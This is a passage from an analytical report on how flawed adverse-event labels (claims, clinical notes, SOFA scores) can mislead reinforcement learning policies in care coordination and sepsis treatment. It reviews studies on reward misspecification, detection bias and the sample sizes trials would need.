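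The share of harm that comes from withheld care depends on what counts as withholding. HHS OIG's doctors gave one or more reasons for each of the 128 events they judged preventable:

- necessary treatment not provided, in 5 events (4%);
- inadequate monitoring, in 10 events (8%);
- substandard or inadequate preventive care, in 40 events (31%).

On the strictest reading, withheld care contributed to 4% of preventable harm. Counting all three reasons gives 40 to 55 events (31% to 43%), depending on how much the reasons overlap. That range probably overstates omission a little, because some of the preventive care was given, but badly.

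The figures also cover only people who were already in hospital, so they leave out people whom no clinic would see or no coordinator called. In outreach, a call or text rarely injures anyone directly, so failing to act is probably the larger danger.

An acute event indicator captures some of this harm, because a missed refill can lead to an emergency visit, but it misses members who get worse at home and never seek care.

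### Labels from clinical notes

Staff notes contain much of what a claim leaves out. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a recent systematic review, reports that staff record a substantial amount of important drug safety information only as narrative text. Its largest group of studies, 26 in all, uses language models to find adverse drug events in clinical notes and other health record text. The models are attractive because they could save labour. According to *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, another review, expert chart review has been the gold standard but is labour-intensive, while older automated methods often miss subtle or new cases.

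High scores in this field can come from fairly easy tasks. The systematic review cites a study in which GPT-4 scored 0.921 out of 1 at recognising mentions of adverse drug reactions in text. To turn a mention into a reward, the program also has to identify whether the event happened to this patient, when it began, how bad it was and which decision came before it. Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* that adverse events in cancer care lead doctors to pause a drug, lower the dose or monitor the patient more closely, and that much of the evidence for these decisions is in unstructured text. These changes can happen without a hospital admission, so notes could add events that an acute care indicator leaves out.

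Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*. They looked for wrong doses of epinephrine (adrenaline) and delays in giving it in 300 ambulance charts of children whose hearts had stopped. Two clinical experts reviewed each chart. In one version, a language model read the guidelines and the chart and decided whether an error had occurred. In the other, called SAFE-AI, the model only extracted facts such as the child's weight, the dose and the times, and fixed code then applied the clinical rules.

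| | Overdoses found | Overdose alarms that were right | Delays found | Delay alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 90% | 72% | 98% | 66% |
| SAFE-AI | 79% | 85% | 98% | 69% |

In the same results, SAFE-AI's overall accuracy is 85% for overdoses and 94% for delays, although the paper's abstract gives 97.9% and 91.6%. The language model alone found more overdoses but raised more false alarms. It sometimes flagged a delay based on one unclear time, even though other parts of the chart showed that the crew had given the drug promptly.

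For delays, SAFE-AI provides a much better label than the billing codes in Classen and colleagues' study. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the charts without a delay, so a comparison of two policies using its labels would still show around nine-tenths of the real difference between them. It also identifies withheld care, which claims rarely show. But the rule for a late dose of epinephrine is unusually clear, and SAFE-AI would need a new set of rules for every other kind of harm.

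SAFE-AI's alarms would also be less reliable for rarer events. Delays appear to have occurred in about 13% of these charts. If SAFE-AI had the same error rates for an event that followed 1.8% of decisions, as in the Waymark data, only about one alarm in five would be correct. A designer could ask a clinician to check every alarm, which is much less work than reading every chart, but the clinician would still not see the events that the program missed.

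Reading notes also doesn't settle what should count as harm. The research group's earlier classification included failure to give epinephrine at all, but this test left it out. The experts disagreed mainly about cases where the crew rushed the child to hospital instead of treating at the scene, which might be a failure or a reasonable choice. Trujillo and colleagues measured how well the system agreed with expert reviewers and did not use its output to train a policy. A fair test would be to train the same algorithm on claims labels and on note-based labels, then ask clinicians to judge both sets of recommendations without knowing which was which.

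## When do fewer recorded events not mean less harm?

An event penalty trains a program to find the policy with the fewest recorded events. That policy is also the least harmful if recording errors affect every policy alike. But when the errors depend on what the coordinator does, the program can learn to prefer the more harmful action, and more data won't correct this.

### When the ranking survives

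Suppose the record shows an event after a share d of harmful decisions (the detection rate) and a share f of harmless ones (the false-positive rate). As in the comparison of billing codes with chart review,

recorded rate = f + (d − f) × true harm rate.

For a sequence of decisions, with a penalty of c per event, this becomes

recorded value = (d − f) × true value − c × f × (1 + γ + γ² + …).

Here the true value is the score the policy would get if the penalty applied to every harm and nothing else. The sum in brackets has one term for each decision in the record.

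If d and f are the same in every situation and after every action, and all records have the same length, the last term is identical for every policy. If d is also greater than f, meaning the label is better than chance, the first term is the true value times a positive number. The policy with the best recorded value therefore also has the least harm. Under these conditions, even a label that catches only a tenth of all harm ranks policies correctly.

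Fewer recorded events need not mean less harm when records differ in length, because a policy with fewer decisions produces fewer false positives. Suppose the record captures 92% of harms, has a false-positive rate of 2%, and there is no discounting. Under one policy, a member's record has ten decisions with a 1% risk of harm each, so the expected number of harms is 0.10 and the expected number of recorded events is 0.29. Under another, the record has five decisions with a 4% risk each, so expected harms double to 0.20 but expected recorded events fall to 0.28, which gives the second policy a slightly better score.

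### When the errors depend on the action

Now suppose home visits really are safer than texts, but a visiting coordinator notices more of what goes wrong.

| Action | True harm | Share of harm recorded | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Text | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |

A program trained on the recorded rate would recommend texts, although they come with 50% more harm. Ten times as many records would make the two recorded rates more precise, which would make the program more likely to give this wrong recommendation.

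Without false positives, the ranking reverses when the detection rate for texts, divided by the rate for visits, falls below the ratio of true harm from visits to true harm from texts. That ratio is two-thirds here, so if visits reveal 90% of harm, texts look safer once they reveal less than 60%. A much smaller difference in false-positive rates can also reverse the ranking. If both actions revealed 90% of harm and texts had no false positives, visits would look worse with a false-positive rate of just over 0.9%. Such a low rate is enough because harm is rare, so the rate applies to nearly all decisions.

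Recording errors can make an action look better than it is even when they depend only on the member's situation and are the same for every action that could be taken today, because today's action affects her situation next month. If daily calls lead a member to stop answering her phone, nobody hears about her falls any more, and a label based on coordinators' notes would make it look as if the calls had reduced them.

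### Contact brings illness to light

Insurance claims record a billed emergency visit whether or not anyone phoned the patient that week. But outreach affects how often serious illness leads to a visit, so a designer who cares about serious illness can't treat detection as independent of outreach.

Suppose a nurse visits the member with diabetes, finds an infected ulcer on her foot, and rightly sends her to the emergency department that day. The decision receives a reward of −1. If the coordinator had sent a text instead, nobody would have looked at the foot, and surgeons might have had to amputate a toe two weeks later. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, that admission lowers the return by only 0.81, so the amputation scores better than the early referral unless the neglected infection leads to an average of at least 1.23 recorded events at the two-week mark.

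A designer could choose not to penalise visits that staff arranged. The program could then avoid the penalty by recommending a referral whenever a member seemed likely to go to hospital anyway.

### Harm moves to a service that nobody counts

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, part of the 2010 US health reform law, financially penalizes hospitals for a recorded event. It cuts Medicare payments to hospitals where more patients than expected come back as inpatients within 30 days. The penalties began in October 2012 for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

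A patient can return to hospital without counting as a readmission. A patient kept overnight under "observation" is officially an outpatient, as is one treated in the emergency department and sent home. Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that readmissions for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. They found no link within hospitals between the two changes and concluded that observation stays did not explain the fall. Wadhera and colleagues, in the *BMJ* in 2019, counted every kind of return from 2012 to 2015 and found that the total rose slightly, because growth in observation stays and emergency visits more than offset the fall in readmissions.

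Studies of deaths also disagree. In *JAMA* in 2018, Wadhera and colleagues found that the programme was associated with more deaths within 30 days of discharge among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, though not heart attack. In *JAMA Network Open* the same year, Khera and colleagues found no sign that it had changed the trend in deaths. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme, so the estimated effect depends partly on how researchers project that earlier trend. It is uncertain whether the programme caused deaths, but a hospital's readmission rate alone couldn't have shown whether it did.

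An outreach program can learn which actions send people to places where their visits aren't counted, even though it can't reclassify a hospital stay. If only emergency department visits and hospital admissions count as adverse events, a referral to an urgent care centre carries no penalty. That referral may be better care for a sore throat but dangerous for chest pain.

### Treatment that changes the score

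SOFA, the organ failure score in the sepsis rewards, depends partly on the treatment. Its circulation part gives 1 point for a mean blood pressure below 70 mmHg. It gives 3 points for the vasopressor norepinephrine at doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 points for higher doses.

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure drops to 60 and a doctor starts a low dose of a vasopressor. The pressure recovers to 75, but SOFA rises by 2 points, so the SOFA term of Raghu and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.25. If the doctor then stops the drug too early and the pressure drops back to 60, SOFA falls by 2 points and the term adds 0.25. The SOFA term on its own therefore favours withholding the drug. The lactate term and the final score for survival usually favour giving it, so the policy as a whole may still be sound.

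SOFA counts the vasopressor dose because a patient who needs norepinephrine to keep a normal pressure is sicker than one who doesn't. This causes trouble only when the program also controls the dose. The heparin study also used SOFA in its reward, but its program chose an anticoagulant, so it couldn't improve its score directly by stopping a vasopressor.

Designers sometimes deliberately penalise giving a drug. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for testing treatment policies. Its sepsis reward combines a smoothed SOFA-based score with a separate penalty for vasopressor use, so a policy can score better by using less of the drug even if the patient does not improve. But Wang and colleagues also monitor lactate separately as a measure of safety, which could reveal when a policy harms patients by giving too little vasopressor.

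### A good correlation can still produce a bad policy

A strong correlation with harm in past records isn't enough to justify using an imperfect label as a reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in four simulated tasks that included traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. With five of the nine, optimising the proxy more strongly led to worse results on the true goal, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened even where the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation.

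One kind of flaw they list resembles the readmissions problem. For example, a city that measures congestion only on highways can improve its figures by pushing traffic onto local streets.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under some existing policy. In its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than that existing policy.

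The home visit example meets this definition. Suppose coordinators currently use visits and texts equally often. The correlation between recorded events and true harm is then about 0.81, which most designers would find reassuring. A program that minimises recorded events would switch every patient to texts. The recorded rate would fall from 1.65% to 1.5%, but true harm would rise from 2.5% to 3%.

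#### Insulin dosing in a simulator

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their ideas on a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, among other tasks. The true reward measures the patient's health risk from high or low blood sugar, while the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. They started with a program that imitates a standard automatic insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

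| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the standard controller | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for choosing different actions from the imitator | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for reaching different situations and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made the patient's health risk about eight times worse. Penalizing actions that differed from the imitator's prevented this harm but gave no improvement, because small differences add up over many doses. The simulator allows a new dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the imitator at any one decision, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. In care coordination, a policy that phones each member slightly less often than coordinators do now could also look close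 to current practice every week and still lose touch with people over a year.

These experiments show that reward hacking can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings partly to make sure it would occur without a penalty. They also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a health plan wouldn't have.

The choice of "true" reward is a judgement. In the same simulator, Pan and colleagues had used health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true reward, to represent a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units, or 105 days' supply for someone who uses 40 units a day. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward despite causing an extra emergency visit, if it saved more than that amount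 of insulin.

#### How far a policy can safely move

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how well a new policy does on the true reward. If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the existing policy, then

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the change in a reward from its value under the existing policy, in standard deviations of that reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy changes the share of time spent in each combination of situation and action, and is zero when those shares stay the same. The result applies only if the new policy avoids combinations that never occur under the existing one.

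This guarantee is very weak for a rare event. In the home visit example, switching everyone to texts gives a χ² of 1, so the proxy would have to improve by 0.59 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any benefit. But the recorded rate is only 1.65%, and cutting it to zero would improve the proxy by just 0.13 standard deviations. Even if every recorded event disappeared, which is impossible, the formula would guarantee a benefit only while the share of texts, now 50%, stayed below about 61%.

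The formula covers the worst case, so a policy beyond that limit may still be good. If the errors are equal for every action and the records are equally long, the ranking stays the same however far the policy moves from current practice. A designer who can't show that the errors are equal has to rely on keeping the policy close to current practice.

By that standard, the Medicaid systems differ greatly in their exposure to errors in the label. HACO mostly imitates coordinators, so it has had little chance to exploit those errors. SARSA increases substance use support from under 0.1% of decisions to 26%, and that change alone gives a χ² of more than 65, which is far too large for any useful guarantee.

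Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found that the earlier method still let policies drift into situations that the existing policy rarely reached, because its χ² estimator was undertrained. But their own method requires choosing the correlation, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so when the true reward is unknown. A health plan could estimate the correlation by having clinicians review a random sample of records, though the estimate would describe only current practice.

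### When one group's harm is harder to see

Detection can also differ between groups of patients. For people with both Medicare and Medicaid, for example, Medicare pays most hospital bills first, so a Medicaid plan's own claims may be incomplete.

The best-known case of this problem involved cost rather than emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that a widely used program for selecting patients for extra care used their predicted future cost as a measure of need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients and the program treated lower spending as lower need.

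Basu and colleagues report average returns by race in the HACO paper, for care that coordinators had already given.

| Group | Count | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 51,925 | −0.150 | −0.154 to −0.147 |
| White | 91,546 | −0.177 | −0.179 to −0.174 |
| Asian | 12,843 | −0.199 | −0.206 to −0.192 |
| Hispanic | 17,046 | −0.206 | −0.212 to −0.199 |
| Other | 93,105 | −0.218 | −0.221 to −0.216 |

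Age made little difference, with averages from −0.188 for members under 35 to −0.196 for those aged 65 and over.

Black members had the best average return, about 15% closer to zero than white members'. They may have had fewer emergencies. They may also have gone to hospital less often when they were ill, because of distance, cost or earlier bad treatment, or had shorter records with fewer chances for a penalty. If the two groups had equal rates of serious illness and equally long records, recording 90% of that illness among white members and 77% among Black members would be enough to produce the gap. Poor access to clinics can also lower returns, by adding emergency visits. The returns alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

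The counts by race and the counts by age each add up to about 266,000, although the study has 168,126 patients. If some patients appear more than once, the intervals are too narrow and the averages may be wrong. The counts for men and women do add up to the right total, but Basu and colleagues counted everyone of unknown sex as male, so part of the difference between the sexes may come from missing data.

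The feasibility-guided paper gives a second set of model-based estimates, from a sample of 2,000 records. Within each group, the estimates for its new policy and a comparison policy were almost identical. Under the new policy, Black and white members had nearly the same value, at −0.123 and −0.127, while the "other" group was again the worst at −0.206. The interval for the "other" group (−0.235 to −0.180) doesn't overlap with the one for white members (−0.151 to −0.107), although Basu and colleagues say that the estimates overlap across groups.

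### Two ways to set a threshold for each group

That paper's system, FG-FARL, replaces HACO's single risk threshold with one for each group. It can set the thresholds by either of two rules:

- The *coverage* rule applies HACO's method within each group, so it keeps the same share of every group's decisions (90% in the main runs).
- The *harm* rule gives each group the highest threshold at which the recorded event rate among its remaining decisions stays within a cap. The cap is the event rate that a single threshold for everyone would leave, plus a tolerance of 2 percentage points.

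A group with fewer than 200 decisions in the data for setting thresholds gets the single threshold instead.

When patients were grouped by race, the coverage rule kept 87.5% to 88.1% of each group's decisions, and events followed 1.1% to 1.2% of those kept. The harm rule kept 99.6% to 99.7%, and events followed 1.6% to 1.8% of those. Basu and colleagues present the harm rule's result as high coverage while staying within the caps.

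The groups stay within their caps because the caps are too loose to restrict them. A single threshold leaves an event rate of about 1.15%, and adding the tolerance of 2 percentage points gives a cap of about 3.15%. The event rate across all decisions, with no filter, is only 1.82%. Any group with a rate below 3.15% can keep practically all its decisions and still meet the cap. This also explains why changing α, the setting for the single threshold, from 0.05 to 0.20 made no visible difference to coverage or event rates. The tolerance would have to be below about 0.67 percentage points for the cap to exclude anything in a group with an average event rate.

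A tighter cap would make unequal detection matter. Suppose the cap were 1.2% and records captured 90% of harm in one group and 60% in another. With no false positives, the rule would allow a true harm rate of 1.33% in the first group and 2% in the second, while treating the two as equally safe.

The coverage rule avoids that error. If the record misses the same proportion of harm for everyone in a group, their predicted risks all fall but keep the same order, so the rule removes the same decisions. But it removes the same share of decisions from every group, even when one group's actual risk is much higher.

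## How much does the learned policy change with the definition, and how can that be tested?

Faults in a label matter only if they change what the program recommends. The simplest check is to train the same algorithm twice on the same records, changing only the reward, and count the recommendations that differ. The Medicaid papers vary their risk thresholds and the weight on staff effort, but they don't report policies trained on a different event or outcome window. Most of the evidence therefore comes from intensive care.

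### A penalty for four hazards in sepsis

The AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis system, learned from a single score, which was +100 if the patient survived to 90 days and −100 if the patient died. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues checked whether it recommended obviously dangerous doses, then retrained it with a penalty for them. They defined four hazards from expert opinion and the literature. In the table, central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

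| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Decisions about such patients | Clinicians made that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

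Festor and colleagues then compared each recorded clinician decision with what the AI Clinician would have recommended. It recommended the hazardous option less often than clinicians did in three scenarios, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Doctors don't agree on where low blood pressure begins, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs and found the same pattern.

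For the retraining, they subtracted 30 points whenever a clinician's recorded decision matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that changing the policy required a penalty of this size. Survival and death differ by 200 points, so one hazardous decision counts as much as a rise of 15 percentage points in the risk of death.

| | Hazardous decisions | Share of 984,269 decisions | Estimated value |
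|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

(The clinicians' counts in the first table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total, so one of the figures may contain a slip.)

The new penalty removed only 5.7% of the original program's hazardous recommendations. Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12% reduction compared with clinicians, but the original program accounts for more than half of that. One possible reason for the penalty's small effect is that the AI Clinician sorts patients into groups and recommends the same dose to everyone in a group. If a group includes patients with blood pressures of 50 and 65, the program can't treat them differently, whatever the penalty.

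The estimated values are a poor measure of survival. With final scores of plus and minus 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that more than 99% of patients survived, and the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that only half did. Both survival rates are implausible. The values of 99.5 and 90 were also calculated with different rewards, and adding penalties lowers the estimate anyway, as Festor and colleagues point out. Scoring both policies with the original reward would have shown whether the change reduced expected survival.

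The hazard counts have a different weakness. They measure the same thing that the new reward penalised, so they show that training responded to the penalty but not that patients would be safer. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, and Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated it because these patients were otherwise fairly well. If so, the penalty could teach the program to give some patients vasopressors they don't need. The retrained program did recommend low doses of vasopressor more often.

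### Rankings that change with the reward

Two years later, *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger experiment on sepsis records. It compared ten policies under three rewards, using nine measures and 13 patient groups. With five runs of each combination, this made 17,550 evaluations. The three were the reward of plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, the 2017 formula based on SOFA and lactate, and a penalty based on NEWS2, an early warning score calculated from vital signs.

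The best method depended on the reward. In the full test set, deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard algorithm, came first most often under the NEWS2 reward, and Conservative Q-learning did so under the survival reward. Under the SOFA reward, a program that imitated doctors came first more often than any of the reinforcement learning methods. These rankings don't measure how many patients would get a different dose if the reward changed.

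Luo and colleagues also included policies that no doctor would use, such as random doses or the maximum dose for everyone. The table gives some of their results under the NEWS2 reward, where returns closer to zero are better. The doctors' average return, calculated directly from the records, was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
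| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random dosing scored higher than the doctors' dosing on both estimates. On the doubly robust estimate, giving everyone the maximum dose of both drugs ranked second of the ten policies. Luo and colleagues are surely right to conclude that the estimates are unreliable.

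Weighted importance sampling weights each patient's record. For every decision, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the estimated probability that a doctor would choose it, then multiplies these ratios across the record to get the weight. If doctors choose a dose 4% of the time but the model of their behaviour estimates 1%, the ratio for that decision is four times too large, and three such errors in one record make its weight 64 times too large. A few unusual patients can therefore determine the result. Luo and colleagues found that the model of doctors' behaviour was least accurate where its probabilities were small.

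As with the penalty-only rewards described earlier, an early death would improve many patients' scores under the NEWS2 reward by cutting off later penalties. The reward subtracts up to 1 point at every step and only 1 more for a death, so the step penalties must account for at least 3.39 of the doctors' 4.39 points.

### The same algorithm with four rewards

A more recent study, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the reward better. It used 25,370 intensive care stays and changed only the reward, keeping the algorithm, the network and all its settings the same. Three of its rewards resemble those in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

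The fourth comes from discharge summaries. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 (died after a rapid, possibly preventable decline) to 5 (recovered well). A neural network then learned a reward for each four-hour step, so that patients with better scores tended to have higher total rewards. On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

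Tan and colleagues argue that the estimated values of policies trained on different rewards can't be meaningfully compared, because each value is in its own units. They instead measured how far each policy's doses were from the doctors' doses for each patient, and tested whether patients with a larger gap did worse. Each standard deviation increase in the gap was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death for all three rewards they compare most closely, which were based on survival, on SOFA and lactate, and on discharge summaries. The summary-based policy had the strongest associations with days free of organ support, faster recovery from shock and lower drug doses. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the associations were weaker.

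These results suggest that the reward changes how aggressively the learned policy treats patients, even when the policy's apparent link with survival stays the same. But the method of comparison has a serious flaw. For a policy that never gives any drug, the gap from the doctors' doses is the dose the doctors gave, and doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often. A smaller gap would therefore appear to be linked with survival, faster recovery and lower doses, even though the policy is useless. Tan and colleagues adjust for how ill patients were at the start but not for how they got worse later. Their comparison with random doses doesn't rule out the problem, although a comparison with a no-drug policy, which Luo and colleagues included, could show how large it is. Tan and colleagues do say that their results are associations and not evidence of cause.

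### How the time step affects the policy

A designer can change the learned policy by dividing time differently, even if the event and the penalty stay the same. Most researchers group irregular records into equal time blocks, such as the four-hour steps in the sepsis studies. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that 43 of 50 healthcare studies had resampled their data to regular intervals.

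Grouping events into time blocks can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:10 and raises the insulin dose at 9:20. If both fall in the same block, the program may treat the high reading as a result of the dose. Frost and colleagues examined real intensive care records for cases where a glucose reading led to a change of insulin within the same block. Even with one-hour blocks, the order was reversed in more than 70% of these cases.

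To find out whether this harms patients, they used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They changed it so that decisions came at irregular times, and used a capable program as the doctor to produce records for 30 virtual patients. They then trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions resampled at intervals of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours, and let each trained program treat the virtual patients.

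Programs trained on the resampled records did up to 60% worse than those trained on the originals. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated doctor whose decisions they had learned from. Fitted Q evaluation, the method used in the Medicaid studies, did not reveal this. On records in two-hour or four-hour blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved, though its predictions were fairly accurate on the original records. The simulator chose decision times at random, regardless of how ill the patient was, so Frost and colleagues warn that the effect may differ in real care.

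The same reversal could happen in care coordination. If a member goes to the emergency department on Thursday and the coordinator phones her on Friday to follow up, a weekly block puts the call and the visit in one row. The call then gets a penalty for a visit that had already happened.

Discounting also depends on the time step. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) published 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients with the original timing intact. They trained each algorithm once with a discount factor of 0.95 per decision and once with 0.999 per minute. Under the first, a dangerous reading at the next decision counts for 95% of its weight, whether that decision comes after 20 minutes or four hours. Under the second, it counts for 98% after 20 minutes and 79% after four hours. The two versions produced different policies from the same records. The dataset also includes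 survival at five time points, from 1 to 28 days, so other researchers could use it to compare rewards directly.

### When a wrong reward may do little damage

There is also evidence that the definition sometimes hardly matters. Li and colleagues found that pessimistic algorithms often learned good behaviour from wrong rewards, because they stayed within the recorded data. In one example, a program has to cross a grid to reach a key without touching lava. The recordings end early when the lava is touched, and the longest ones lead to the key, where the program can stay forever. A pessimistic algorithm learned the same successful route from each of three wrong rewards, while simple imitation of the recordings failed.

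If every policy that stays within the data is good, a wrong reward can't do much harm. Li and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where this may apply, because qualified people make the decisions and step in before a disaster.

It is most likely to hold where staff follow a good protocol closely and where records stop early mainly because something went wrong. An insulin protocol on a well-run ward might nearly meet both conditions. Sepsis records fit less well, because a patient who recovers quickly also has a short record.

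The Medicaid data look like a poor fit. A program trained to imitate coordinators predicted which of the nine actions they would choose no better than chance. This suggests that the records contain nearly every action for most kinds of members, so staying within the data rules out very little and the learned policy depends mostly on the reward. The algorithm also matters. Conservative Q-learning, which several of the healthcare studies use, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on one of the simulated walking tasks.

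In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every step that the simulator had marked as unsafe, then trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. On most tasks in a safety benchmark, this worked about as well as the best specialised methods. HACO's risk gate is similar, but it deletes decisions with a high predicted risk of a recorded event, so any harm missing from the records stays in HACO's safe set.

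### Tests that can reveal a faulty label

Evaluating a policy with the label it learned from can't reveal flaws in that label. In the earlier example, home visits led to less harm than texts, but visiting coordinators noticed more of it, so texts had fewer recorded events. A policy that recommended texts would look better on recorded events alone. If the designer also scored it on harm found by careful chart review, the two results would conflict, and clinicians could examine which measure is closer to what matters.

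#### Other definitions of the event

The easiest test is to retrain the program with other reasonable definitions. A health plan could try windows of 7, 30 and 90 days, leave out planned admissions, or count admissions but not emergency visits. It should then report how often the recommended action changes, because two policies can have similar estimated values and still recommend different actions for many members.

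Some recommendations will change by chance. If the team retrains with the same label on a different random sample of members and 30% of the recommendations change, then a 35% change under a new label is little evidence that the label made a difference, while a 60% change would be much stronger evidence.

Zhao argues that this kind of analysis should be a main result, not a minor check. He thinks that when small changes in the reward produce very different policies, there is a problem with how the researchers specified the goal, and they shouldn't simply pick the policy with the best score. Stable recommendations are only weak reassurance, because if every definition uses claims, no version of the policy will account for illness that never reaches a hospital.

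#### Outcomes left out of training

A designer can also keep some outcomes out of the reward and use them only to check the policy. Wang and colleagues do this with lactate in their sepsis simulator. For care coordination, these outcomes might include deaths, blood sugar tests, evictions and members' own reports of pain.

These outcomes are most useful when they come from a different source than the reward. Hospital costs, for example, would be a weak check on a policy trained to reduce hospital visits, since neither captures a member who stays home in pain. Tan and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem. The team gave the language model discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know how the patient fared, along with each patient's length of stay and dialysis status. Some of the outcomes used for evaluation had therefore already influenced the reward.

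With old records, this test still relies on off-policy evaluation, so it can't remove bias from hidden reasons for a coordinator's choice.

#### Blind review of disagreements

Clinicians can judge recommendations without waiting for outcomes. The team would select members for whom two policies disagree, hide which policy gave which advice, and ask clinicians which advice they would follow. If clinicians prefer one policy's advice in 60% of these cases, reviewing about 200 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The SARSA chart review also used about 200 cases.

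The reviewers should also see some cases where the policies agree, because both may be wrong. However, the reviewers can only use what is in the chart, and they may favour advice that resembles their own habits.

### How large a trial would need to be

None of these tests shows what would happen if staff used the recommendations. Researchers can start with a silent trial, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients but staff don't see the recommendations. This can show whether the data arrive in time and how often the advice is impossible to follow. To find out whether the advice prevents harm, researchers need to assign it at random.

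In the Waymark data, an event followed 1.82% of decisions. Suppose a new policy would reduce that by a tenth, to 1.638%. For a trial with 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number of decisions needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.0182 and p₂ is 0.01638. The answer is about 80,000.

That calculation assumes independent decisions. At 16.5 decisions per member, 80,000 decisions would require about 4,900 members in each arm. But a member's decisions are correlated, because someone who went to hospital last month is more likely to go again. If that correlation were 0.05, the trial would need about 1.8 times as many decisions, or about 8,700 members in each arm. The trial would need even more if it randomized whole teams or coordinators. With 50 members per coordinator and a correlation of only 0.005 among each coordinator's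 decisions, each arm would need about 500 coordinators.

Staff will also ignore some of the advice. If they follow it half the time and the event rate falls by 5% instead of 10%, the basic sample size requirement rises from 80,000 decisions to about 330,000.

A trial can be much smaller if it includes only high-risk members and counts people instead of decisions. In the SARSA study, about half of the members had visited an emergency department in the previous six months. If half of a similar group would visit one in the next six months, detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 members in each arm, assuming researchers assigned members individually. The result would apply only to members at similarly high risk.

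Random assignment removes the bias from coordinators' hidden reasons, but it doesn't correct the label. A policy that loses contact with members could still reduce recorded events. Researchers would need at least one other measure of harm, such as deaths or a blind review of a random sample of members, including some with no recorded event.

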